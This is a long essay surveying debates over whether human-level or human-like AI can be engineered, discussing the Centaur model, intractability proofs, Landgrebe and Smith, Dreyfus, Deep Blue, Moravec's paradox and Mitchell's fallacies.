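They collected 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people had made more than ten million choices, and rewrote each person's session as text. The text for one game might describe a tree with level 4 leafiness, the player pressing J to reject it, and the 50 points that planting it would have earned. Then they took Llama, a language model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers, and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the total. They trained only the new numbers to predict what each person did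 next, which took about five days on a single graphics processor.

They tested Centaur on people whose sessions they had left out of its training. They scored each model by the probability it gave to the person's actual choice, on a scale where lower is better. Even odds on a choice between two buttons would score 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and psychologists' specialised models 0.56. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments they compared.

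Centaur also did well on experiments that were new to it. Its training data, Psych-101, included a game about spaceships looking for treasure, and Centaur could predict what people did in a version with flying carpets. When the experimenters added a third option to a game that had two, Centaur's prediction error was 0.42, against 0.98 for a specialised model fitted to the two-option game. It also predicted answers to logic questions better than Llama did, although its training included no experiments on logical reasoning. Training even made its internal activity slightly better at predicting brain scans.

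These are impressive results for a system built without a theory of the mind. But Centaur may still not behave like a person, because predicting someone's next move is easier than playing the whole game as they would. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game that has two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the odds swap halfway through without warning. Most people stay with a machine for many turns, so a program that always predicts that they will repeat their last choice will usually be right. But if the program plays the game itself, it never switches machines, even after the odds change.

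Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play this game, feeding its own choices back to it. It adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine to the end. They compared Centaur with a simulated player that learned by Rescorla and Wagner's rule, not with real people. The original Llama was worse than Centaur at predicting the simulated player's choices but better at switching machines as that player did.

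They got a similar result with human data from a game that measures how much people explore when they have more turns left. Centaur did not show the pattern that the game was designed to reveal. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored much as people do in this game and scored 54 points on average, compared with 53 for people. A player can earn a normal score without choosing as people do at each stage, so both findings may be accurate. The newer test is harder, and Centaur needs to pass it before psychologists can use the model in place of volunteers.

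### Does Centaur understand the games?

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, gave Centaur less information on the four tasks where it had done best. In one version they removed everything except the list of buttons the person had pressed, and Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. In another they replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. A system that followed instructions would have pressed J, which would have made it useless for predicting people who had never received that order. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.

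Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns in the data, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. But it must do more than that, since it predicted better with the original text in every case. It was also trained to predict people who were following other instructions, so ignoring a strange one may be sensible. The result reflects at least as badly on psychology. If a list of button presses is enough to beat a specialised model that has all the details of the task, that model must be missing something quite simple about how people behave.

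In other tests, Centaur performed well outside human limits. Jeffrey Bowers and his team at the University of Bristol found that it could recall up to 256 digits, where people usually manage about seven, according to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The human mind in software it is alive* (2025). They also got it to respond in a millisecond. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) argues that nothing in the system imposes the basic constraints of a human mind, and that it would explain little even if it passed such tests.

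Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) develop this objection in *Not Even Wrong*. A theory of memory has to rule some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. They argue that a system like Centaur could be trained to reproduce that pattern as easily as the real one. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted a human player with 64% accuracy and an artificial one with 35%, but that difference depends on the data they trained it on. Orr and colleagues are asking what it would have learned from different data, because a method that can fit almost anything doesn't explain why people are the way they are.

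Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues, in *Virtually Impossible*, illustrate the difference with a pocket watch. After watching its hands for a few hours, a programmer could draw a perfect copy on a screen. The copy would keep time without a spring, so it wouldn't help explain why the real watch stops after several days if nobody winds it.

Binz largely accepts this. He told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet provide a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". Olivia Guest, one of van Rooij's co-authors, told the newspaper that prediction was a misleading distraction in this case because Centaur was not built on any theory of cognition.

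That seems too strong, because Binz and colleagues did use Centaur to improve an explanation. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen between two products after seeing which of four experts rated each one positively. A second language model, DeepSeek-R1, produced the explanation that people picked the product with more positive ratings and used the best expert to break ties. This fitted the choices better than existing theories but much worse than Centaur. The researchers then looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and found that people sometimes picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture of the two considerations, and the new model predicted people's choices as well as Centaur and was still simple enough to write down.

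This is one small decision about products, and people still had to notice the pattern. But it shows how an opaque system can help psychologists by revealing that something is left to explain. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) takes this favourable view and regards Centaur as a step towards more accurate explanations. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that similar results don't show similar thinking. That is right, but psychologists can use Centaur in this way without supposing that it thinks like a person.

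A larger collection, Psych-201, has about 208,000 participants. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports a finding from this data that the training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant makes it worse at predicting what people do, and that the effect grows with each generation of models. If so, making these systems more useful has been making them less like people, which is what one would expect if human-level and human-like intelligence are different goals.

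### Is cognitive science one science?

Binz hoped Centaur would be a step towards a single theory of the mind. Many of the founders of cognitive science in the 1970s also wanted such a theory. In 2019 Rafael Núñez and colleagues studied publications in the journal *Cognitive Science*, along with researchers' affiliations and citations, and found that psychology had come to dominate the field. They concluded that cognitive science had not become the unified discipline its founders intended.

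Several replies appeared the same year. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.’s (2019) ‘What happened to cognitive science?’*, say that these measures fail to capture what the field is like, and that it is thriving. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* accepts the facts but says that cognitive science is alive and has taken a path its founders did not expect. Gentner (2019) adds that the field's central idea, that thinking consists of computations on representations in the mind, has hardly changed, although its theories and methods have changed enormously.

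The number of psychologists is a poor measure of how much is known about thinking. A few people in different fields who read one another's work developed the dopamine theory without a unified discipline. The lack of one may matter more for questions that cross several fields. Cassimatis asks, for example, how a mind combines logic, memory and judgements of probability when the best models of each work in completely different ways.

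Cassimatis thinks the field's standards are a bigger problem than its organisation. He compares cognitive scientists to people who study birds by predicting how fast they flap their wings. Such researchers could produce many accurate models without finding out how birds stay in the air. By their standards, the Wright brothers' aeroplane would have been a failure because it didn't flap its wings. Similarly, psychologists can predict reaction times and errors very accurately without explaining how people manage to be intelligent.

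Centaur is an extreme case of what worried him, because it fits a huge amount of human behaviour and explains very little. But he proposed the opposite of what Dietrich and colleagues recommend. He wanted researchers to build programs that behave intelligently first, and try to match the details of human behaviour afterwards. In 2006 he imagined a program that could discuss someone's schedule as well as a human assistant, and said the work behind it would very likely contain powerful new ideas about the mind.

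Language models can now hold that conversation. Their builders did have new ideas, mostly about how to train large networks, but cognitive scientists still don't agree on how a person finds the relevant fact in a fraction of a second. Cassimatis seems to have been right that engineers could go ahead without knowing this, but too hopeful about how much they would learn in the process.

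## Has anyone proved that human-level cognition cannot be engineered?

Most critics of the engineering argument say that building a mind is much harder than it looks, but cannot say how much harder. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to show mathematically that training a machine to behave as people do would take an astronomical amount of computing. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022; second edition 2025), arguing that no mathematics can describe the mind well enough for anyone to build one. Neither argument proves its conclusion, but the reasons they fail matter to the wider disagreement.

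### What "intractable" means

A finished sudoku is easy to check but can be hard to produce. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and P is the class it can solve quickly. A single trick might exist that makes every problem in NP easy to solve, in which case P and NP would be the same class (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Most computer scientists doubt this, but nobody has proved them right. A problem is NP-hard if a fast way of solving it would provide a fast way of solving everything in NP. So if P and NP differ, no NP-hard problem can be solved quickly.

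"Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*³. In *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing* (2015), van Rooij describes a method that takes 2ⁿ steps. On a computer that performs 1,000 steps a second, this method needs 12 days when *n* is 30 and 35,000 years when *n* is 50. A method that took *n*³ steps would finish the larger problem in about two minutes.

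Better computers barely help with problems of this kind. A machine a million times faster could solve the problem of size 50 in about 13 days, but would need more than 35,000 years for one of size 70. If building a mind is intractable, the growth in computing power that supporters of the engineering argument rely on will do little to make it feasible.

### Dr Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. She can draw as many examples as she has time for, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. Her examples contain no errors, and she can use any existing or future learning method. She also knows that a suitable program exists, because the authors grant that human thought is a form of computation.

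Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit *K* that meets this condition:

probability that the program's behaviour suits the situation ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

|*B*| is the number of possible behaviours, and |*B*ₛ| is the number that a person might display in situation *s*. Dividing one by the other gives the score of a program that picks at random. The size of the problem, *n*, is the length of the description of a situation. The margin ε(*n*) can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

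This is a very low standard. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, and 64 of them are things a host might do when a guest says that it is cold. A random choice would be suitable 6.25% of the time. If *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², or 0.01%, the program's choice has to be suitable only 6.26% of the time. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program reliably, as long as its chance of success is more than negligible.

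### The proof

The proof begins with a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives a stream of examples, each a string of *n* zeros and ones followed by one extra digit. They are guaranteed that either a fast program no longer than *k* predicts the extra digit every time, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. They must work out which is true.

These possibilities are hard to tell apart, even though they are very different. Trying every program would settle the matter, but each extra binary digit of length doubles the number of programs to try. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara, which implies that the puzzle is intractable.

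They then argue by contradiction. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She can apply it to the puzzle by treating the strings as situations and the extra digits as behaviours. The method gives her a program, which she tests on new examples. If no program can do better than chance, hers won't. If a perfect program exists, her method has some chance of finding one that does better than chance, and she can keep running it until it does. Even if the method works only one time in a hundred, the chance of it failing 500 times in a row is less than 1%. She would therefore soon solve a puzzle that nobody can solve quickly, so she cannot have a fast method.

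Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in "the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call such systems "decoys". They argue that because nobody can solve AI-by-Learning in a reasonable time, any system people do build must go wrong in an exponentially large number of situations. If it seems human, they say, people have not tested it hard enough. They say the same about systems that reproduce only one broad ability, such as language or reasoning, because people can apply these abilities to almost anything. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because engineers who could quickly make and join the pieces would have a fast way to make the whole.

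On this view, even a machine that passed every existing test would only show that the tests were too easy. A sound proof could justify that attitude, but only if it were about human behaviour.

### Learning to sort pictures

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the proof fails. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that it starts with examples of what people do, but then requires the learning method to work on examples from any source that a computer could imitate quickly. A method that learns human behaviour may not work on anything else, just as children can learn their parents' language without being able to crack codes.

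Guerzhoy shows that the same reasoning would rule out things that computers already do. If the situations are photographs and the suitable behaviours are their correct labels, anyone with a fast method for learning the labels could also solve the puzzle quickly. They could give the method the puzzle's strings as photographs and the extra digits as labels, then check whether the resulting program does better than chance. The same logic would then imply that nobody can have a fast method for learning to label photographs. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to label the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

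A defender of the theorem could reply that intractability concerns how the work grows, and that the photographs in ImageNet may be small enough to manage. Van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in very simple situations. But this reply does not help with Guerzhoy's other example, sorting pictures by whether their average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A picture of four dots with brightnesses of 30, 90, 200 and 60 averages 95, so it counts as dark. A learner that doesn't know the cut-off can try every whole number on the scale and keep the one that best fits the examples. This takes 256 tries however large the pictures are, and the work in each try grows in proportion to the number of dots.

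The brightness example also shows where the argument goes wrong. Suppose somebody gives this learner strings from the puzzle that follow a hidden rule unrelated to brightness. None of its cut-offs fits, so it reports that there is no rule, even though the hidden rule fits perfectly. It has failed at the puzzle, but it can still sort pictures by brightness. A method for learning human behaviour could likewise fail at the puzzle and still learn human behaviour.

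In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy says van Rooij and colleagues showed that, under some standard assumptions, there are patterns a computer can produce quickly but cannot learn quickly from examples. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. Showing that human behaviour is one of these patterns would require facts about human behaviour.

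Van Rooij has emphasised that the proof allows only sources of data that a computer could sample from quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes too little, because it still allows a source of ungrammatical gibberish that no person would produce. Human behaviour is much more orderly. Chess players, for example, usually make legal moves.

A learner can use this order if its design suits the data. For example, the networks that succeeded on ImageNet have convolution built in, which suits photographs because a cat can appear anywhere in them. Researchers call a built-in assumption like this an inductive bias. No learner is best for every possible problem, but one with suitable biases can be very good at the problems people care about.

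According to a report in Neerlandistiek (2024) of a talk by van Rooij, the theorem holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". An engineer who wants to build a mind would naturally make such assumptions. Guerzhoy admits that nobody may ever find the right biases for human behaviour, but points out that nobody has proved that they don't exist.

### Saying hello

The low standard in AI-by-Learning causes a further problem. Van Rooij and colleagues chose it to make their result stronger, because if even a tiny improvement on chance is out of reach, anything better must be too. But a low standard is also easy to meet. Suppose that in one situation out of a hundred somebody says hello. A simple learner could pick up from examples that people say hello back, and produce a program that does this and otherwise picks at random. With the numbers used earlier, its behaviour would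 be suitable this often:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.0625 ≈ 0.072

The program succeeds 7.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for one that always picks at random. The improvement is more than ninety times the required margin. This very stupid program therefore meets the standard for human behaviour, unless greetings become vanishingly rare as situations get more complicated.

Nobody would call the program human-like, but anyone who wants a more demanding standard has to define it and then prove that no fast method can meet it. This is one of the barriers in Guerzhoy's title. He thinks human-like behaviour has to be defined precisely before anyone can prove such a result about it, and van Rooij and colleagues have not given a precise definition.

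Some things that people do may be impossible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy considers someone who encrypts messages with a secret list of random numbers. Neither a machine nor the person's closest friend could learn to predict the encrypted text without seeing the list. A machine that failed at this could still be as intelligent as a person. To save the theorem in this way, its defenders would need to identify an ability that matters to intelligence and that machines cannot learn from examples.

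### Hard in general, easy in practice

An NP-hard problem can have many easy cases. Suppose a host has to decide whom to invite to a party, subject to conditions such as "Ann or Bob must come" and "Bob or Carol must stay away". When the conditions can mention any number of people, finding out whether some guest list meets them all is NP-hard. But when each condition mentions only two people, a computer can find out quickly, even with 10,000 conditions, by following chains of implications to see whether they lead to a contradiction. For example, if Ann stays away, Bob must come, so Carol must stay away.

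Computer scientists call the general result a worst-case result because it shows only that every method is slow on some cases. Guerzhoy thinks van Rooij and colleagues have treated a worst-case result about learning as if it were about one particular case, human behaviour. He has not shown that human behaviour is one of the easy cases, and doesn't claim to.

Van Rooij made much the same point herself in 2015. She wrote that a theory of a mental ability may be intractable only because it covers situations that the ability never has to deal with. She advised looking for a narrower theory that is tractable and still fits what people do. AI-by-Learning seems to need narrowing in the same way, because it covers every pattern that a computer could produce quickly, and human behaviour is only one of them.

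People seem to cope with problems that are intractable in general. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), which van Rooij co-wrote, gives the example of choosing a rational action in every situation a person might face. People presumably manage because they meet only some of these situations.

Computers also do better in practice than worst-case results might suggest. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a blog post, says that AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while secret codes remain unbroken. Cryptographers design codes to be unlearnable, but human behaviour is probably easier to learn, because people need to understand one another and children learn a lot from examples. Children start with a brain that evolved for this kind of learning, though, and nobody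 knows how hard it would be to give a machine the equivalent.

If worst-case results were enough to stop engineers, they would stop cognitive scientists too. Against Professional Philosophy's *intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) describes an earlier set of theorems from van Rooij's circle about a scientist named Dr Conjectura, who has data about a cognitive system and wants to infer the process that produced them. The theorems show that finding an explanation of limited length that fits the data is also intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that nobody can automate either the creation or the explanation of minds, and recommend slow, careful theoretical work instead. But if scientists can make progress on an intractable problem with ingenuity and background knowledge, engineers may be able to as well.

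Guerzhoy's 2026 paper also argues from evolution. If producing creatures with human language were intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would rather doubt that P and NP differ than believe in so much luck. This doesn't follow, because intractability concerns what happens as problems get bigger, and evolution had to produce brains of only one size. Evolution also didn't produce them by imitating people, so its success would not contradict the theorem even if the theorem were sound.

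### What a sound theorem would establish

A sound version of the theorem would support the distance claim only for machines built from examples of human behaviour. Dr Ingenia can use any method, but those examples are her only information about people. An engineer with an accurate brain scan or a good theory of the mind would have more information.

The theorem would also be about human-like rather than human-level behaviour. In AI-by-Learning, a program gets credit only for doing what a person might do, so a Go program that found better moves than any person would play could do very badly. A machine could therefore become as capable as a person without solving AI-by-Learning, although van Rooij and colleagues say their result covers both "human-like" and "human-level" AI.

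Part of their aim was to refute the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They say anyone who claims this needs a fast procedure that is certain to succeed. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But most engineers don't need it to be inevitable, and people can have good reasons to expect an invention without proof that it will work.

Van Rooij and Guest repeated the "decoy" charge in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence: What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They cite the theorem to support the claim that AI systems cannot realistically approximate human thought and behaviour reliably across domains. They also warn psychologists not to replace the people they study with such systems.

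Psychologists can take this warning seriously without accepting the theorem, because Centaur's trouble with the slot machines is reason enough to be careful. But calling a machine a "decoy" criticizes how closely it resembles a person, and that criticism could apply even to a machine that did everything as well as people do.

### Can mathematics describe a mind?

Landgrebe and Smith's argument does not depend on how long a computer would take. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, examines the first edition of their book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). The main steps are roughly these:

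1. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To do that, engineers would need a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
3. The system is complex, and no mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system well enough.
4. So nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence.

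Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" to mean more than having many parts. A complex system's behaviour also depends on more of its past than the last step or two, as when a remark at dinner refers to something that happened at breakfast, and averages leave out important information about the system. They regard turbulence in a fluid as one of the simplest examples, and say that the error in any approximate model of a complex system will grow exponentially.

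This is a real obstacle to prediction. If an error doubles every minute, a one-millimetre error in the position of a leaf in a river grows to about a kilometre in 20 minutes. But engineers built steam engines without being able to predict every swirl of the steam. Similarly, a machine that talks doesn't have to predict what a particular person would have said next. It has to say something sensible, which people do without being able to predict their own conversations.

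Rapaport therefore rejects the first step. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith are asking for a perfect copy of a mind, which would have to be a particular person's mind because there is no generic brain. A machine with human-level intelligence only needs abilities somewhere within the human range, however it achieves them.

Rapaport also thinks Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". Some things are logically impossible. For example, no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because assuming that one could leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean this kind of impossibility, but give no comparable proof. They mostly argue that existing mathematics is inadequate. They think the advance needed would go even further than the invention of calculus, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. Rapaport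 replies that prehistoric hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either. He adds that the complex-systems experts Landgrebe and Smith cite deny that such systems are incomprehensible, and call them "algorithmic".

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that even an imperfect machine would have to act in a world full of complex systems, including the weather and people. But people have the same difficulty. A farmer decides when to plant without knowing exactly what the weather will be in June. Rapaport argues that all thinking must leave out most of the world, and that a machine's model could be just as incomplete and still be good enough.

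Their more specific objection to machine learning is that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Like van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, this is a claim about what machines can learn, but it has no proof. Rapaport suggested in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though he distinguishes between processing language and understanding it.

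If Landgrebe and Smith were right, nobody could ever build a machine with human-level intelligence, a much stronger conclusion than the complexity objection. Dietrich and colleagues would be waiting for a theory of the mind that could never be complete enough to use. But the second step of the argument, that builders must be able to predict what they build, is doubtful even if the first is true. Evolution produced brains without a model of what they would do, and engineers who train a neural network often can't predict its answers.

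## Does success at one task show that general intelligence is near?

Nobody has proved how hard it is to build a mind, so people usually judge how close general intelligence is by what machines can already do, such as winning at chess or passing an exam. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that researchers had been wrong from the start to treat such successes as evidence that general intelligence was closer. He looked at their work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and in most of these areas he found an impressive early success followed by unexpected difficulties.

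Translation was his clearest example. By 1954 a researcher had built a mechanical dictionary, which replaced words in one language with words in another. Government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation over the next ten years, and researchers learned mainly that grammar and meaning were far more complicated than they had suspected. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained that researchers had been so hopeful because they had solved many problems quickly and thought only a few were left, but the ones they had solved were the easiest.

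Dreyfus later borrowed Bar-Hillel's name for this kind of reasoning, the first-step fallacy. It is the assumption that AI research has been moving along a continuum that ends in human-level intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. Shortly before 1965, the researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the Moon. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a later version by his brother Stuart, an engineer, in which the climber is a monkey.

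Early success at one task can't show whether AI researchers are on a path to general intelligence, because early progress looks much the same whether or not the path leads there. A monkey that climbs a tree gets perhaps thirty feet closer to the Moon, but it will soon run out of tree, and nothing it learns about climbing will help it build a rocket. Someone on the first rung of a ladder has also taken only one step, but can reach the top by continuing to climb. To tell which case they are in, researchers would need to know something about what lies between their programs and general intelligence.

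### How Deep Blue chose its moves

Many researchers expected chess to reveal a good deal about what lies between success at one task and general intelligence. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The following year he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. They also described their theorem-proving program as a way to learn how to solve difficult problems, such as playing chess and understanding English prose.

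When Deep Blue won in 1997, it did so mainly by searching through possible moves. A chess player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so the number of possible sequences is roughly:

30ⁿ, where *n* is the number of moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one

This comes to 729 million sequences for six moves and about 5 × 10¹⁷ for twelve. At its average speed of 200 million positions per second, Deep Blue would have needed more than 80 years to examine that many.

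A chess program can skip most sequences of moves by using a method called alpha-beta search. Suppose the program finds that if it moves a rook, it will end up a pawn ahead even after the opponent's best reply. It then considers moving its queen, and the first reply it examines captures the queen for nothing. It doesn't need to examine any other replies, because the queen move is already worse than the rook move. In the best case, when the program always tries the strongest moves first, this reduces 30¹² sequences to about 2 × 30⁶, or 1.5 billion. Deep Blue could have searched that many in seven or eight seconds.

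The program needs to score the position at the end of each sequence of moves. Deep Blue added up points for things like captured pieces and the safety of the king. Its designers tried to include every consideration they found in chess books, and added others to address known weaknesses of computers. They built all this into special chips. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, and that the machine had 480 of them.

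People don't play like this. Dreyfus cites an estimate that a human player considers far fewer than 100 positions before making a move. He thought players first "zero in" on a promising part of the board, without listing possibilities, and then start "counting out" what might happen there. He concluded that a program that could only count out would do badly at chess because the possibilities multiply too quickly. He was probably right about people, but Deep Blue showed that a machine could win without zeroing in as they do.

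Little of Deep Blue carried over to other tasks. Its chips could list the legal moves of a bishop and judge whether a king was safe, but neither skill helps with understanding English prose. A conversation has no list of legal moves and no final position to score. Engineers could reuse the general idea of search, but they had known about it for decades before Deep Blue.

### Why is seeing harder than chess?

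Chess seems to require great intelligence because people find it difficult. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought a task's difficulty for people was a poor guide to how hard it would be to automate. He wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox.

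His explanation, which Mitchell quotes, is evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for about a billion years, and large parts of the human brain have evolved to do both unconsciously. Deliberate reasoning is much newer, and he calls it "the thinnest veneer of human thought". People are so good at recognising faces and walking through crowds that they hardly notice doing it. They are beginners at chess by comparison, which makes it easier for a machine to beat them.

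Simon made the mistake that Moravec describes when he said that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than 100 milliseconds. Recognising your mother takes about that long, and this kind of recognition turned out to be one of the hard parts of cognition to reproduce in a machine.

The paradox supports the complexity objection because it explains how intelligent people could honestly underestimate the mind. They can observe themselves reasoning, but they can't observe most of what makes the reasoning possible. The paradox is only a tendency, though, with exceptions. Telling day from night is an ancient ability that is very easy to build into a machine, and breaking a good code is a recent ambition that is hard for everyone.

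Moravec's explanation also seems to depend on how engineers build the machine. If they have to write instructions, they will struggle with anything people do unconsciously, because nobody can say what the instructions should be. A neural network doesn't need instructions, which is partly why labelling photographs has been easier than the paradox suggests. Movement may be a better example of the paradox, since engineers have huge collections of pictures and text to train networks on, but nothing similar for the feel of picking up a cup. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, accept that machines had made considerable progress at perception and movement, but still call the asymmetry "surprisingly resilient".

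### Which of Mitchell's fallacies still hold?

In 2021, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, described four fallacies that lead people to expect human-level AI too soon. Some of her points may no longer hold, because a single model can now write computer programs, translate, solve mathematical problems and answer questions about photographs.

The first fallacy Mitchell describes is the belief that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence, which is the first-step fallacy. IBM, for example, described its quiz-playing program Watson as "a first step into cognitive systems". Mitchell also cites a description of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence, which now looks less foolish. OpenAI got later models to do many more things by using larger networks, more data and further training, whereas IBM could not have taught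 its chess program Deep Blue to write letters by giving it more chips. A method's ability to keep learning new tasks without engineers starting again for each one is a much better sign than its performance at a single task, though it still doesn't show that the method will reach every task.

The next fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that tasks are as easy or hard for machines as they are for people. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng claimed that if a typical person can do a mental task in less than a second, AI can probably automate it now or soon. In the 2017 lecture *Artificial General Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus tested this claim with a photograph of a no-parking sign covered in stickers. Google's captioning system had described it as a refrigerator filled with food and drinks, presumably because its training data included few such signs.

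Current models can usually describe a picture like that, so Ng was closer to the truth than he seemed in 2017. But the effort a task takes people is still a bad guide to whether machines can do it. GPT-5 could solve difficult mathematical problems, yet Hendrycks and colleagues scored it zero on storing new long-term memories, which toddlers do without trying.

Mitchell takes the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND. He suggested that they use a name like G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood something. Mitchell finds the same habit in an IBM executive's claim that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and in the names of tests such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Machines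 had outscored people on that test, but it covered only a limited part of what people mean by understanding language, and a machine could do well on tests of this kind by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions.

This warning is at least as useful now that companies sell "reasoning" models. But a program can deserve its name by McDermott's own test. A model that can answer questions about a story written this morning and explain its joke to a child has a much better claim to the word "understand" than Watson did. People can accept that claim without assuming that the model understands as they do.

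The last fallacy Mitchell lists is that intelligence is all in the brain. Her example is Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing power would match a human brain, to which she adds, "No body needed!" She thinks that human concepts depend on having a body, and part of her evidence is that everyday language uses physical metaphors, such as "grasping" an idea or "falling behind" with work. In a talk the same year, reported by Millhouse and colleagues, she described a related fallacy, that intelligence can exist in a pure form, without any particular creature's goals, limits and biases.

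Of the four points, this one has held up least well as a claim about what machines can do. Models trained mostly on text can do a wide range of tasks competently without having bodies. They may have learned second-hand from the physical experience of the people who wrote the text, but in that case an engineer can get much of the benefit of a body without building one. The point is stronger as a claim about human-like intelligence, and it may also matter for machines that do physical work, such as in a kitchen.

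### Papert's reply

Dreyfus's strongest opponent was Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 1965, Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and described a program that lost to a ten-year-old novice. Papert (1968) recounts in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that he arranged for Dreyfus to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt, which won easily. When a newsletter printed the game beside Dreyfus's remark, Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about the programs of the time, not making a prediction.

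Papert admits that this was a debating point, but he also had a serious argument. He said Dreyfus asked only whether computers could play chess, when he should have asked how well a given computer could play and how much better a larger one would be. Even if the failures of the early 1960s showed that those machines were too weak, a machine with a million times their capacity might succeed. Papert complains that Dreyfus's theory "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'".

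Papert's example is draughts. Dreyfus had written that computers played draughts better than chess because a program could explore every possibility as many as twenty moves ahead. Papert put the average number of legal moves at about seven per position, which gives 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, sequences. A computer examining a million sequences per second would take about 2,500 years to choose one move. The draughts programs had evidently succeeded in some other way, so Dreyfus had not explained why computers played draughts better than chess.

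Papert also accuses Dreyfus of assuming that if one method fails, or if he can't think of a method, then none exists. Dreyfus had mocked researchers for promising a machine that could read print, saying it was nowhere in sight while the Moon project was well under way. Papert says that by 1968 several dozen kinds of print reader were on sale, and that the main obstacle had been making them cheaper than typists.

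These are good replies to the claim that AI had reached a wall. They are much weaker evidence that a chess program is a step towards general intelligence, and Papert doesn't really say that it is. He concedes that a program which does one thing well is "more like an idiot savant than like an intelligent man". He thought intelligence comes from having a great deal of knowledge and ways of using it, which would make the mind complex mostly because of how much it contains. An intelligent machine would therefore have to be large, and he thought the main obstacles to building one were money and a shortage of talented people.

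He also suggests that what builders learn from an early machine can matter more than what the machine does. He says nobody should measure Greenblatt's program by its chess, any more than they should measure the Wright brothers' first flight by its twelve seconds in the air. Greenblatt had designed his program so that programmers could easily understand and change it.

### A first step that did lead somewhere

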